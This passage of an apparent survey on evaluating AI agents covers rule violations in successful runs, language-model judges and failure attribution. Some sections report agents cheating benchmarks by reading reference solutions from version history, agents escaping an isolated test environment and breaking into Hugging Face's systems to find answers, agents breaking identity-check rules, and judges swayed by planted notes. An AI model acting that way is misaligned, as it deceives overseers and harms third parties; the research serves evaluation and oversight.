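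Most of the violations were minor, however. Of the 723 that AgentPex counted in Claude's runs, 449 were cases in which the agent sent the customer a message and called a tool in the same turn. The system prompt forbids this. The rule makes some sense, because a message sent alongside a call can't take account of the call's result, but breaking it rarely harms anyone. In 11 other cases, Claude did arithmetic itself when the rules required a calculator tool, which is riskier but does no damage if the answer is correct.

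The separate scores were more informative than the aggregate. The three models had similar outcome scores, with between 37.5% and 41.4% of runs successful, but they broke different rules. Only o4-mini changed accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times, though it never combined a message with a tool call. Ranking the models by average aggregate score would have put o4-mini first, at 62.9, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 62.6 and Claude at 57.6, despite this security problem.

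Sharma and colleagues point out that the aggregate can also count one mistake twice. This happens when the extraction model files a single instruction under two headings, for example as a rule about messages and a rule about the order of steps.

To test whether the scores predicted success, the researchers compared the message evaluator's scores with τ²-bench's outcomes. The AUC was 0.680, meaning that a randomly chosen failed run scores lower than a randomly chosen successful one about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With a cut-off of 65 points, the evaluator flagged 48% of the failed runs. It is therefore a weak substitute for checking the final state. But AgentPex's main job is to find rule-breaking in successful runs, so a perfect match with outcomes would also be a bad sign, and the AUC can't show whether AgentPex does that job well.

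There is little direct evidence of how reliable the judges are. People checked 13 violations that the message evaluator had reported and found no false alarms, but all 13 came from the telecom domain. The researchers also did not measure how much the scores would change if the judges graded the same run again.

Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Evaluating a run took about nine model calls, 139 seconds and $0.019, so checking a thousand runs would cost about $19. Reading the results would be harder. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will start to ignore alerts if a tool reports every style violation alongside every skipped identity check.

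### Why estimates of corrupt success differ so much

Rule-breaking was less common among successful runs in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), which used a program instead of a judge to compare agents' tool calls with written rules. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes agents to prompt injection, most successful runs by the small model Qwen3-8B broke no rules.

| Source | What counts as a violation | Successful runs with a violation |
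|---|---|---|
| Yu | A tool call that breaks an encoded rule | Fewer than half |
| Cao and colleagues | Failing any of six checks, including checks on messages | 27% to 78% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Breaking any extracted rule or departing from the predicted plan | 48 of 58 |

These studies used different models and tasks, which explains part of the spread. The rest probably comes from which rules each study counted. Yu's program did not count misquoted prices or invented policies, which were among the most common faults in the runs that Cao and colleagues read.

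Successful runs should also contain few forbidden tool calls, because a forbidden write can leave the database in the wrong state and make the run fail the outcome check. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes how the tool carries out the forbidden change without returning an error, so the agent has no signal to correct itself and the transcript can look successful. A program that blocks such calls can therefore raise the success rate as well as compliance, but only if the rule depends on facts in the database and the tool would otherwise have allowed the call.

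Outcome scores therefore catch some of the worst writes. They tend to miss false statements, skipped confirmations, checks made too late, and writes that would have been correct for a different customer. A rate of corrupt success is hard to interpret without the list of rules used to measure it, so evaluators should publish the two together.

### Testing rules one at a time

The studies so far graded runs of existing tasks, which may never test a given rule. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds tests for each rule. Its software extracts rules from the system prompt and the tool descriptions, and a language model adds others that a business of that kind would normally have. Each rule is rewritten in three parts, such as "given that a customer booked within the last 24 hours, when the customer asks to cancel, then the agent may cancel." The software sets up a database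 in which the "given" part is true, has a simulated customer make the request, and checks the agent's messages, tool calls and changes to the database against the "then" part.

On τ²-bench's three domains, this produced 551 rules, and human reviewers judged 88% of them correct. Agents on DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke 89 of the rules, and agents on Qwen-3.8-Flash broke 121. These counts don't depend on the automatic checker, because two of the researchers reviewed every run. Of the violations the checker reported on DeepSeek, 82.6% were real.

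In about 60% of the runs with a confirmed violation, the violation could not be detected from the final state alone. In roughly 40% of the runs with a violation, the database had not changed at all. In the rest of the undetectable cases, the agent made a change that could have been legitimate, such as adding a bag to a reservation, but did so without the customer's confirmation or for someone who did not own the reservation. These percentages can't be compared with those in the table above, which are shares of successful runs.

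Quan and colleagues did not count violations of the rule against sending a message together with a tool call. In ordinary tests, DeepSeek agents broke this rule 69.3% of the time and Qwen agents 32.2%. Counting it would have added the same violation to every method in the comparison. This is a reason to be sceptical of AgentPex's 83%.

When the simulated customer simply stated the request and answered questions, DeepSeek agents broke only 6 of the 504 rules that the software could test. Most of the 89 violations appeared when the customer behaved awkwardly, for example by stating a false premise or supplying a value that the agent should have looked up. Real customers do both, but nobody knows how often, so the figure of 89 shows how many rules an agent can be led to break but is weak evidence of how often it breaks them in daily use.

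The method tests rules one at a time, and it missed 20 violations on DeepSeek and 25 on Qwen that other methods found, mostly in long conversations where the customer wanted several things.

Many of the broken rules had never been given to the agent (45 of the 89 on DeepSeek and 44 of the 121 on Qwen). For example, an airline agent added a bag to a customer's reservation at someone else's request and charged the customer's credit card. The prompt told the agent to identify the user, but neither the prompt nor the tool description required that user to own the reservation. AgentPex extracts only explicit rules, so it would have had no rule to check this run against. Quan and colleagues treat such cases as defects of the whole system, which the company should fix in the prompt or, better, in the tool. The shop could have its refund tool reject any order that belongs to a different customer,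 so that the safeguard would not depend on the agent remembering to check.

### Runs that pass by cheating

Benchmarks have an unwritten rule that the agent should do the task and not look up the answer. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unearned pass" for a run that gets full marks without showing the ability the task was meant to test. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, audited 3,810 passing runs. A program first searched each record for warning signs. One judge then classified the run, a second challenged the verdict, and another model decided if they disagreed. A run counted as a confirmed violation only if it contained evidence that the agent knowingly bypassed the test or misrepresented its work, and that this affected or was meant to affect the grade.

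On the software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1, and among OpenAI's models it was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The main cause of the violations was that the benchmark's files still contained the reference solutions in their version history. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, another benchmark in the audit, the reported rates were between about 1% and 13%, so a high rate reflects the opportunities for violations in a benchmark as well as the model's tendency to use them.

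Luo and colleagues did not give the models equal access to the internet or to version histories, and they present the comparison as descriptive. They could test one possible explanation for the fall in violations, that a model that stops cheating may fail the task instead and so drop out of the count. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 67%, so most of the fall remains. The evidence for the judges' accuracy is limited. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

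Repairing a benchmark takes more than blocking the exploit an agent used. In one of the researchers' case studies, the first repair stopped the recorded exploit, but agents could still reach the same information another way. The team therefore ran new agents on each repaired task and audited their passes too.

Agents searching for answers have also caused damage outside a benchmark. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. Agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's database. In its fuller August account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI named attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as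 a primary driver.

Difficulty was another factor. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. An outcome score gives them no reason to, because an agent that stops and reports that it is stuck gets the same zero as one that fails after breaking into another company's computers.

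Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They continued the intrusion because they had read about the public version of the test, which also checks whether an agent found the answer by the intended method, and they were looking for a way to pass that check. The check is a kind of process score. OpenAI had left it out of its own grader, so the extra effort could not have raised the agents' scores.

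## Grading whole runs with a language model

Most of the methods in the previous section depend on a judge, so their results are only as reliable as its verdicts. A judge receives the task, the trajectory and a rubric (a written list of criteria). It may also get screenshots or tools for inspecting the environment. Some judges return only a pass or fail, while others label every step or write a report on what went wrong. Designs differ mainly in how they handle long runs.

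### One call for the run, or one for each step

Wang and colleagues tried both approaches when they built the judge for OSWorld-Pro, their benchmark of long computer tasks. Their first version made a separate call for each subgoal at each step. For a run of 55 steps and nine subgoals, which is about average, that means 495 calls just to identify which subgoals the agent was working on. A later version made one call per step, listing the subgoals that earlier steps had targeted. This cut the calls to 55, but they had to run one after another, which was slow. The final version sends the whole run in one request and gets back four labels for each step. A request with hundreds of screenshots can reach 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted it.

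Evaluators can also shorten a run before grading it. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe LiteTrajEval, which they built at Huawei. It works in four stages:

1. A language model reads outputs from past runs and writes rules for recognising warnings and errors. This happens once for each type of task.
2. A program applies the rules to a new run and marks each step "ok", "warning" or "error".
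3. The program removes repeated text and cuts the run to 50,000 characters, trimming the "ok" steps first and the errors last.
4. A single call to a judge returns rubric scores, the steps that probably caused the failure, and an explanation.

The test set had 73 failed runs, 44 from the multi-agent system Magentic-One and 29 from retail tasks like those in τ-bench. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, LiteTrajEval reported a problem in 43 of the 44 and 26 of the 29. AgentRx, which calls the model several times per run, reported one in 43 and 25 with the same judge. LiteTrajEval's results also matched people's judgments about where the failure was more often. It graded all 73 runs for $0.42 in about 31 minutes, while AgentRx cost $2.46 and took almost four and a half hours.

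However, a judge that reported a problem in every run would have scored 100% on this test, because every run had failed. The test therefore doesn't measure false alarms, which would matter a lot to a shop whose refunds mostly go right. Some of the retail failures that LiteTrajEval missed involved a missing confirmation from the customer, one of the shop's five required steps.

### Storing the evidence from earlier steps

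TRACE, a method that Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, reorganises the run instead of shortening it. After each step t, it adds an entry eₜ = (aₜ, iₜ, oₜ) to an "evidence bank", where aₜ is the tool the agent chose, iₜ the input and oₜ the observation. The bank leaves out the agent's reasoning, so the judge can check the reasoning against it. TRACE gives three scores:

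- **Hallucination** is the share of steps in which the agent's reasoning doesn't follow from the evidence it had already collected.
- **Efficiency** applies only to runs with a correct answer. The judge picks the smallest set of entries that supports the answer, and the score is the size of that set divided by the size of the whole bank.
- **Adaptivity** is the share of tool failures after which the agent notices the problem and tries a sensible alternative.

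In the refund run, the second look-up added nothing, so efficiency would be 4/5 if the judge kept the other four entries. TRACE has no list of required steps, so it would not look for the missing eligibility check. But if the orchestrator wrote that the order was eligible, the judge should flag the claim, because nothing in the bank supports it. In systems with several agents, TRACE keeps a bank for each one and checks the reasoning of the orchestrator and the workers against all the banks.

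To test the method, Kim and colleagues took correct solutions from GTA, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, and inserted useless steps, unsupported reasoning and tool failures for the judge to find. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the bank raised accuracy on useless steps from 86.1% to 94.6%, and on unsupported reasoning from 89.7% to 95.2%. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on useless steps rose from 55.7% to 70.5%. On a second test set, the four larger models gained less than two points or got slightly worse. Inserted faults are probably easier to spot than those agents make themselves, so accuracy on real runs may be lower.

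In the paper, Llama 3.3 70B was about as accurate as the larger commercial models and took as little as a third of the time.

### Letting the judge inspect the result

A judge that only reads the record of a run cannot tell whether a file exists. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can check the results themselves. Its software replays an agent's actions to restore the final state of the files, database or office program, which the judge then inspects with tools. For search tasks, the judge can browse the web. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 runs, each labelled a success or a failure.

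The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75.1, so access to the environment can make up for a weaker model.

| Task type | Failed runs it passed, without tools | With tools | Good runs it failed, without tools | With tools |
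|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 49.8% | 49.3% | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| Databases | 69.8% | 56.6% | 11.4% | 6.4% |
| Deep web search | 20.6% | 36.1% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| Spreadsheets | 33.3% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 21.1% |

Giving the judge tools mostly stopped it from failing good runs. It still passed about half of the unsuccessful file runs, and in deep web search it passed more bad runs than it did without tools.

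In the file tasks, DeepSeek had misread a tool's output in about 56% of its wrong verdicts and had drawn the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in about 37%. Missing evidence was rarely the problem. In one task, the agent was told to move every file with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found all the duplicates and considered the strict reading of the task, but accepted the agent's reading as "defensible".

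Shi and colleagues say such judges cost substantially more but give no figure. Each office run needed its own cloud machine. Allowing the judge more turns with its tools improved F1, but more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

### How OSWorld-Pro's judges compare with people

OSWorld-Pro's human labels allow a more detailed comparison. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" labels so that the rarer label counts as much as the more common one. The human row compares two people who labelled the same runs independently.

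| Judge and reasoning effort | Subgoal targeted | Feasible | Progress | Completed | Cost of the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | – |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, maximum | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | $249.60 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, none | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | $188.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, maximum | 97.6 | 62.0 | 69.2 | 94.8 | $155.04 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, maximum | 97.7 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 93.3 | $15.45 |

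The best judge overall, Sol at maximum effort, comes close to people at identifying which subgoal a step targets and whether the step completes it. It is far behind them at judging whether a subgoal is feasible and whether a step makes progress. Wang and colleagues suspect that these last two questions are more subjective. For example, a menu option can seem not to exist until the agent opens the right submenu, and a code change that adds both a feature and a bug may or may not count as progress.

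Those ambiguities can't be the whole explanation, because people faced them too and still scored 91.6 and 94.1. The judge also leans toward marking subgoals as feasible. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while Sol did so in 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. More reasoning apparently strengthened this tendency.

On the other labels, reasoning usually helped, and it raised Sol's score for completion from 67.8 to 94.3. But a little reasoning was sometimes worse than none. Terra's average over the four labels was 77.2 with no reasoning and 75.6 at low effort. Larger models scored higher, though the gains shrank with size. At maximum effort, the average was 75.7 for Luna, 80.9 for Terra and 82.0 for Sol. Luna at maximum effort matches Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the price.

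The benchmark's headline scores depend on the judge's completion labels and on people's feasibility labels, so they avoid the judge's main weaknesses. The figures for how often an agent's clicks make progress are less reliable. A gap as wide as the one between Minimax M3 and Claude Opus 4.8 probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of a few points might not.

Sol also graded its own runs. Wang and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that its grades placed it below four other models, but without human labels for the same runs, nobody knows whether it should have ranked even lower.

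### Judging with and without a list of labels

A rubric can also influence the result by listing the possible answers. AgentAtlas, the framework by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, lists them for an agent's control decisions. The examples here are from the refund shop.

| Decision | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The task is clear, authorised and safe | Looking up the order the customer named |
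| Ask | Important information is missing | The customer has two orders and did not say which |
| Refuse | The action is harmful or not allowed | Someone wants another customer's card details |
| Stop | The task is finished or impossible | The shop has already paid the refund |
| Confirm | The action is sensitive or irreversible | Getting the customer's agreement before paying |
| Recover | An earlier step has failed | The payment tool returned an error |

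Mazaheri and Mazaheri audited what 15 benchmarks measure, giving 2 points for scoring a behaviour directly, 1 for only involving it and 0 for neither. In their detailed table, nine benchmarks score tool use directly, but only two (τ-bench and ToolSandbox) score control decisions directly, and none scores efficiency directly. OSWorld-Pro, which the audit did not cover, reports steps per subgoal. The audit's scores are the two researchers' own judgments, and the 15 benchmarks in the table differ slightly from the 15 listed in the main text.

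They also tested eight models as judges on 1,342 synthetic items. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the items and the correct answers, and no human checked even a sample of them. In one part, the models diagnosed 400 short agent runs, either by choosing from a list of failure types or in their own words. With the list, they agreed with the official label 69% to 95% of the time. Without it, they agreed 54% to 62% of the time. The drop ranged from 14.8 points for gpt-oss-20B to 40.1 for Gemma-4-26B. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored highest with the list, fell from 95.0% to 56.9%.

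Some of this drop may come from the scoring. A program converted each free-text diagnosis into an official label, with a language model handling the unclear cases, and the researchers estimate that 3–5% were mislabelled. Nobody has measured the error rate, but 3–5% would not explain a 40-point drop. Removing the list had less effect on control decisions, where average agreement fell by 3.9 points for the four commercial models and 6.2 for the four open ones. A high score with a list therefore shows that a judge can identify a fault the list names, but is weaker evidence that it would find the fault without the list.

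### Errors that lean one way

Random errors partly cancel out over many runs, but a consistent bias does not. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) showed that even a judge with tools can easily be pushed towards the wrong verdict. Four judges graded runs from five datasets three times each, and the majority verdict was kept. The judges then graded the runs again with one added sentence, which said that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

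In one case, the judge queried a database, confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows as required, and failed the run anyway. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges similarly investigated, stated the right conclusion in their own words, and then adopted the note's verdict. Notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success on four of the five datasets. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run changed about one in ten correct verdicts.

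The note had roughly half as much effect in the agent's own record as in the judge's instructions. Text in a trajectory can therefore sway a judge even when the evidence contradicts it, which is a problem if agents describe their own work too favourably. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that judges should grade records from external systems rather than the agent's narration. For the shop, the judge would grade the payment ledger rather than the orchestrator's statement that it has paid.

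Length also influences judges. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how judges and people rated the wordiness of the same responses. The judges' ratings correlated with raw length at 0.87, while people's correlated at only 0.44. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read images and found that some strongly preferred longer answers regardless of quality. Agent runs need their own tests, because a longer run has extra steps, not just extra words. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes a test that pads a correct run with useless steps and measures how often a judge prefers the longer version. A related test changes the arguments of a tool call, for example by putting the wrong order number in a refund, to see whether the judge notices.

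Judges also differ in strictness. Kim and colleagues had four models grade the same Llama 3.1 8B runs with TRACE. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the reasoning as supported in 68% of steps, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 95%. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models graded one another, and those that received higher scores tended to give lower ones (a correlation of −0.685). This doesn't show that the stricter judges were more accurate.

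### Calibration, programs and panels of judges

If an evaluator knows a judge's error rates, a simple calculation can correct the success rate it reports. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on file tasks. With the error rates in the AJ-Bench table, DeepSeek with tools would pass 91.4% of the good runs and 49.3% of the bad ones, and so report a success rate of about 70%. The correction is

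true rate = (reported rate − share of bad runs passed) / (1 − share of good runs failed − share of bad runs passed),

which gives (0.703 − 0.493) / (1 − 0.086 − 0.493) = 0.50. It works only if the error rates also hold for the new agent. In this example it also more than doubles any sampling error in the reported rate, because the divisor is only 0.42.

The error rates have to come from human labels, and a small sample leaves a wide margin of error. In *ANCHOR* (2026), people checked 100 runs by agents operating graphical software and agreed with the judge on 87, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 92%. People also disagree with one another. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Cohen's kappa between a judge and people was 0.58 for outcomes and 0.43 for the quality of the process. Between people, it was 0.53 to 0.57 for outcomes and 0.36 to 0.45 for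 process. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, which is about the most these labels could show. The annotators of OSWorld-Pro agreed much more closely, probably because they had detailed rules and answered narrower questions.

Another remedy is to have a program check whatever it can before the judge starts. Without a judge, LiteTrajEval's rules detected only 25 of the 44 Magentic-One failures and 9 of the 29 retail ones. Phan and colleagues did not test the judge without the rules, so it is unclear how much the rules helped it. But the shop can use a program instead of a language model to verify that an eligibility check came before a payment, and a false note from a reviewer cannot change the program's answer. For questions that need a judge, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" so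 that it doesn't have to invent a verdict when there is little evidence.

Using several judges reduces random errors but not the ones they share. The psychometric study found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's description of itself in a way people's ratings did not, and adding more judges would not remove this error. Benchmarks can have the same problem. The "correct" labels for 27 of AJ-Bench's search runs came from a majority vote of six language models. Repeating one judge does not solve it either. When Brown and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, the false note still changed many of them. The simple countermeasures they tried reduced the harmful reversals but also made judges ignore notes that would have corrected a mistake.

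If a second judge sees the first one's verdict, that verdict can sway it the way the false note did. Notes attributed to another language model had less effect than those attributed to an expert, but they still influenced the judge substantially. It is safer for each judge to grade the run before seeing any other verdict, as OSWorld-Pro's human reviewers did.

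## Finding the step and the agent where a run went wrong

To know what to repair after a failed run, a developer needs to find which step went wrong and which agent took it. Researchers call this task failure attribution. Methods have improved quickly since 2025, but even strong language models find the exact step only about a quarter of the time on long software tasks. The task is difficult partly because researchers define "the step" in different ways.

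### First mistakes, decisive steps and root causes

If the order in the refund run had been ineligible, the shop would have paid money it did not owe, and the common definitions would place the error at different steps.

| Label | Definition | Step in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | The earliest step that was wrong on the evidence the agent had | 3: the orchestrator asks the customer to confirm a refund that nobody has checked |
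| Decisive step | Any step whose correction would have saved the run | 2, 3 or 4: an eligibility check at any of these points would have stopped the payment |
| Root cause | The earliest decisive step | 2: the records agent repeats the look-up instead of checking eligibility |
| Irreversible write | The earliest change that puts the correct final state out of reach | 4: the payments agent issues the refund |

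Depending on the definition, the blame falls on the orchestrator, the records agent or the payments agent.

The definition of a first mistake comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A step counts as a mistake if it commits the agent to something, is wrong given what the agent knew at that point, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. The second look-up doesn't qualify because it only reads data.

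Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define the root cause through an imagined rerun. Keep every step before t, replace the action at t with a correct one, and run the system again from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is decisive, and the root cause is

t* = min {t : step t is decisive}.

Correcting one step isn't always enough, so in *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover the right answer.

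Omissions are hard to locate under all of these definitions, because a check that never happened has no step of its own. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels τ-bench failures at the irreversible write, or at the point where the agent gave up if there was no such write. *ReplayRCA* (2026) instead scores a diagnosis by whether its fix works in a replay of the run, even if the fix comes after the earliest cause. That suits a developer who only wants the task to succeed, but it can't show which agent was to blame.

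A judge that stops at the first apparent error in a failed run will often stop too early, because the error that ruined the run often comes later. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people annotate 50 failed runs. They found 381 errors, or 7.62 per run, of which one per run was critical. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, another 104 lasted until the end, and 22 stayed unrepaired but affected nothing.

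### From Who&When to the newer methods

The benchmark Who&When (2025) set the terms for most later work. It has 184 failed runs in which people labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. Of these, 126 come from systems that an algorithm assembled and average about nine steps. The other 58 come from a system that people designed, and they average about 52 steps. The benchmark's creators tried three ways of prompting a judge:

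- **All at once:** the judge reads the whole run and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the judge reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the judge decides which half of the run contains the mistake, then repeats the question on that half.

The best results in 2025 were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

Later methods mostly try to separate the source of an error from its consequences. FALAT (June 2026) first has a language model work out how the task should go, without seeing the steps the agents took. It uses this expectation to pick out suspicious steps, then labels whether one step builds on another, corrects it, repeats it, introduces a new error, or has no influence on it. FALAT discards steps whose effects never reach the final answer, keeps up to three candidates, and assesses whether fixing each one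 would recover the expected result.

TrajDebug follows each error through the run. It accepts an error only if it can quote both the agent's wrong claim or action and the instruction or observation it contradicts. It then checks whether the agent resolved the error and whether the error affected the outcome, such as through a wrong order that the agent had already submitted. It keeps a repaired error only if the repair took more than half of the run. A language model then picks the critical step from the remaining errors.

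Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, identify a specific trap, which they call downstream contamination. A wrong click may look harmless, while the failed retries that follow it look terrible, so a method that scores each step separately tends to choose a retry. Their method, SOAP, reads the internal signals of an open language model and passes evidence backwards:

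revised score of step i = S(sᵢ) + γBᵢ

Here S(sᵢ) is the step's own error score, and Bᵢ is the average score of later steps, weighted by how much each one draws on step i. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later steps count. SOAP's main calculation needs no step labels, but tuning it used some labelled runs.

The table gives exact-step accuracy on Who&When. The GPT-4o and SOAP figures cover only half of the runs.

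| Method | Algorithm-built systems | Hand-built system | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 14.8% | 6.9% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 20.6% | 13.8% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, binary search | 22.2% | 4.6% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| CHIEF, an earlier method that traces causes | 37.3% | 17.0% | Rafi and colleagues |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% | Rafi and colleagues |
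| Claude Opus 4.6, direct prompt | 46.8% | 27.6% | Qi and colleagues |
| TrajDebug | 48.4% | 22.4% | Qi and colleagues |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |

Accuracy has clearly risen since GPT-4o, but the sample is too small to rank the newer methods. SOAP's 34.5% on the hand-built system is ten of 29 runs. A direct prompt to Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as FALAT, which used other models, so better models may explain as much of the progress as better methods do.

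Elaborate methods such as TrajDebug may help more on very long runs. Qi and colleagues labelled 400 new failures from τ²-bench and 86 from SWE-Bench Pro. On the τ²-bench runs, which average 29 steps, TrajDebug scored 52.75% and a direct prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.5%. On the SWE-Bench Pro runs, which average 120 steps, TrajDebug scored 24.4% and the best direct prompts scored 17.4%, a difference of only six runs.

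### Why the agent is easier to name than the step

In a run with four agents and 50 steps, a judge guessing at random names the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2% of the time. Naming the right step also identifies the agent, but the right agent may have acted in a dozen steps. A judge that picks a step slightly too late can still name the right agent if that agent took both steps.

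The advantage shrinks in short runs. On *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark whose text runs average about six recorded steps, guessing is right 41% of the time for the agent and 31% for the step. The best method tested on it in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 85.1% for the agent and 88.5% for the step. These scores are averages over slightly different sets of systems, so the higher step score does not mean the step is easier to find, but the large gap from 2025 is gone.

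Broader questions about blame can be even easier to answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* asked whether a failed software run was caused by the agent or by a defective task. A judge that could run code and tests agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (kappa of 0.833 versus 0.929). Weaker judges blamed the task too often.

In a coordinated system, though, the fault may not lie with any agent. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined failures in which the software between a model and its tools could have altered a call. An all-at-once judge attributed 97 of 102 failures to the language model. A protocol that also checked the path of each call agreed with the reference labels at a kappa of 0.77. The trajectory does not show what each piece of software received, so the judge could not have determined from it whether the software had altered a call.

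Fuller records help with this. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark, TraceElephant, recording each agent's inputs as well as its outputs improved attribution by up to 76.5%. If the shop logs only what its payments agent did, nobody can later tell whether the orchestrator sent it a bad request or the software garbled a good one.

### Planted errors and label shortcuts

RecordRoute, published in November 2026, has the highest reported accuracy in this field. It found the exact step where the run went wrong in 90.86% of 6,257 failures from Who&When Pro. It is a small statistical model that compares the words and character strings in each step, and it does not use a language model.

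Who&When Pro creates its failures by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error, so the correct label is certain. RecordRoute did far worse on natural failures than on these injected ones, even after training on each benchmark's own labels. It scored 27.06% on TraceElephant and 37.46% on the 126 algorithm-built runs of Who&When.

RecordRoute seems to have learned signs that an error was planted as well as signs of the error itself. It still scored 86.75% on Who&When Pro after Duan and colleagues hid the content words and removed the task description. On agent software it hadn't been trained on, it found 49.03% of the planted errors, while a rule that always picks the last step found 49.38%. The same rule finds only one of the 126 natural errors in Who&When. RecordRoute averages 54.97% when the eight software frameworks are weighted equally, so it did learn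 something general, but much less than 90.86% suggests.

*VERSE* (2026) shows a similar drop for a different diagnosis tool. In 1,354 runs with one planted fault each, the tool identified the exact step 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time. In 208 natural failures, its first choice matched a step that people had flagged 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random choice.

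Planted errors can still be good training material. *AgenTracer* used them, together with replays of failed runs, to train an 8-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, by up to 18.18% on Who&When.

### When experts disagree about the step

Low scores on natural failures may partly reflect disagreement over the labels. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs. Of the marked steps, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame a different step from one who thinks they could have started by writing code.

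In and colleagues therefore stopped scoring judges against a single correct answer. They ran each judge three times, ranked the steps by how often it chose them, and compared this ranking with the experts' votes. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of a possible 1, while a random ranking scored 0.13. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attribution than they are.

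This can explain only some of the low scores. The experts received no guidance on what a correct run would look like, and they marked all faulty steps instead of the earliest one. Annotators agreed much more when Qi and colleagues asked them only for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure, reaching a kappa of 0.91 on the τ²-bench runs. Even so, the best of seven directly prompted models found that step in only 52.5% of the runs.

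### What happens after the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues looked for first mistakes in 2,518 runs: 1,851 computer-use runs on TerminalBench (tasks in a command-line terminal), 565 software repairs on SWE-bench, and 102 analyses of biological data on BixBench. Two annotators independently searched each run for its first mistake. A third settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs that remained unresolved. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one. For the software and computer-use runs, the team also checked the labels that existing datasets gave to every step.

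After a first mistake, agents recovered and solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, the agent never noticed the mistake. When agents did notice, an error message had usually alerted them, and they caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

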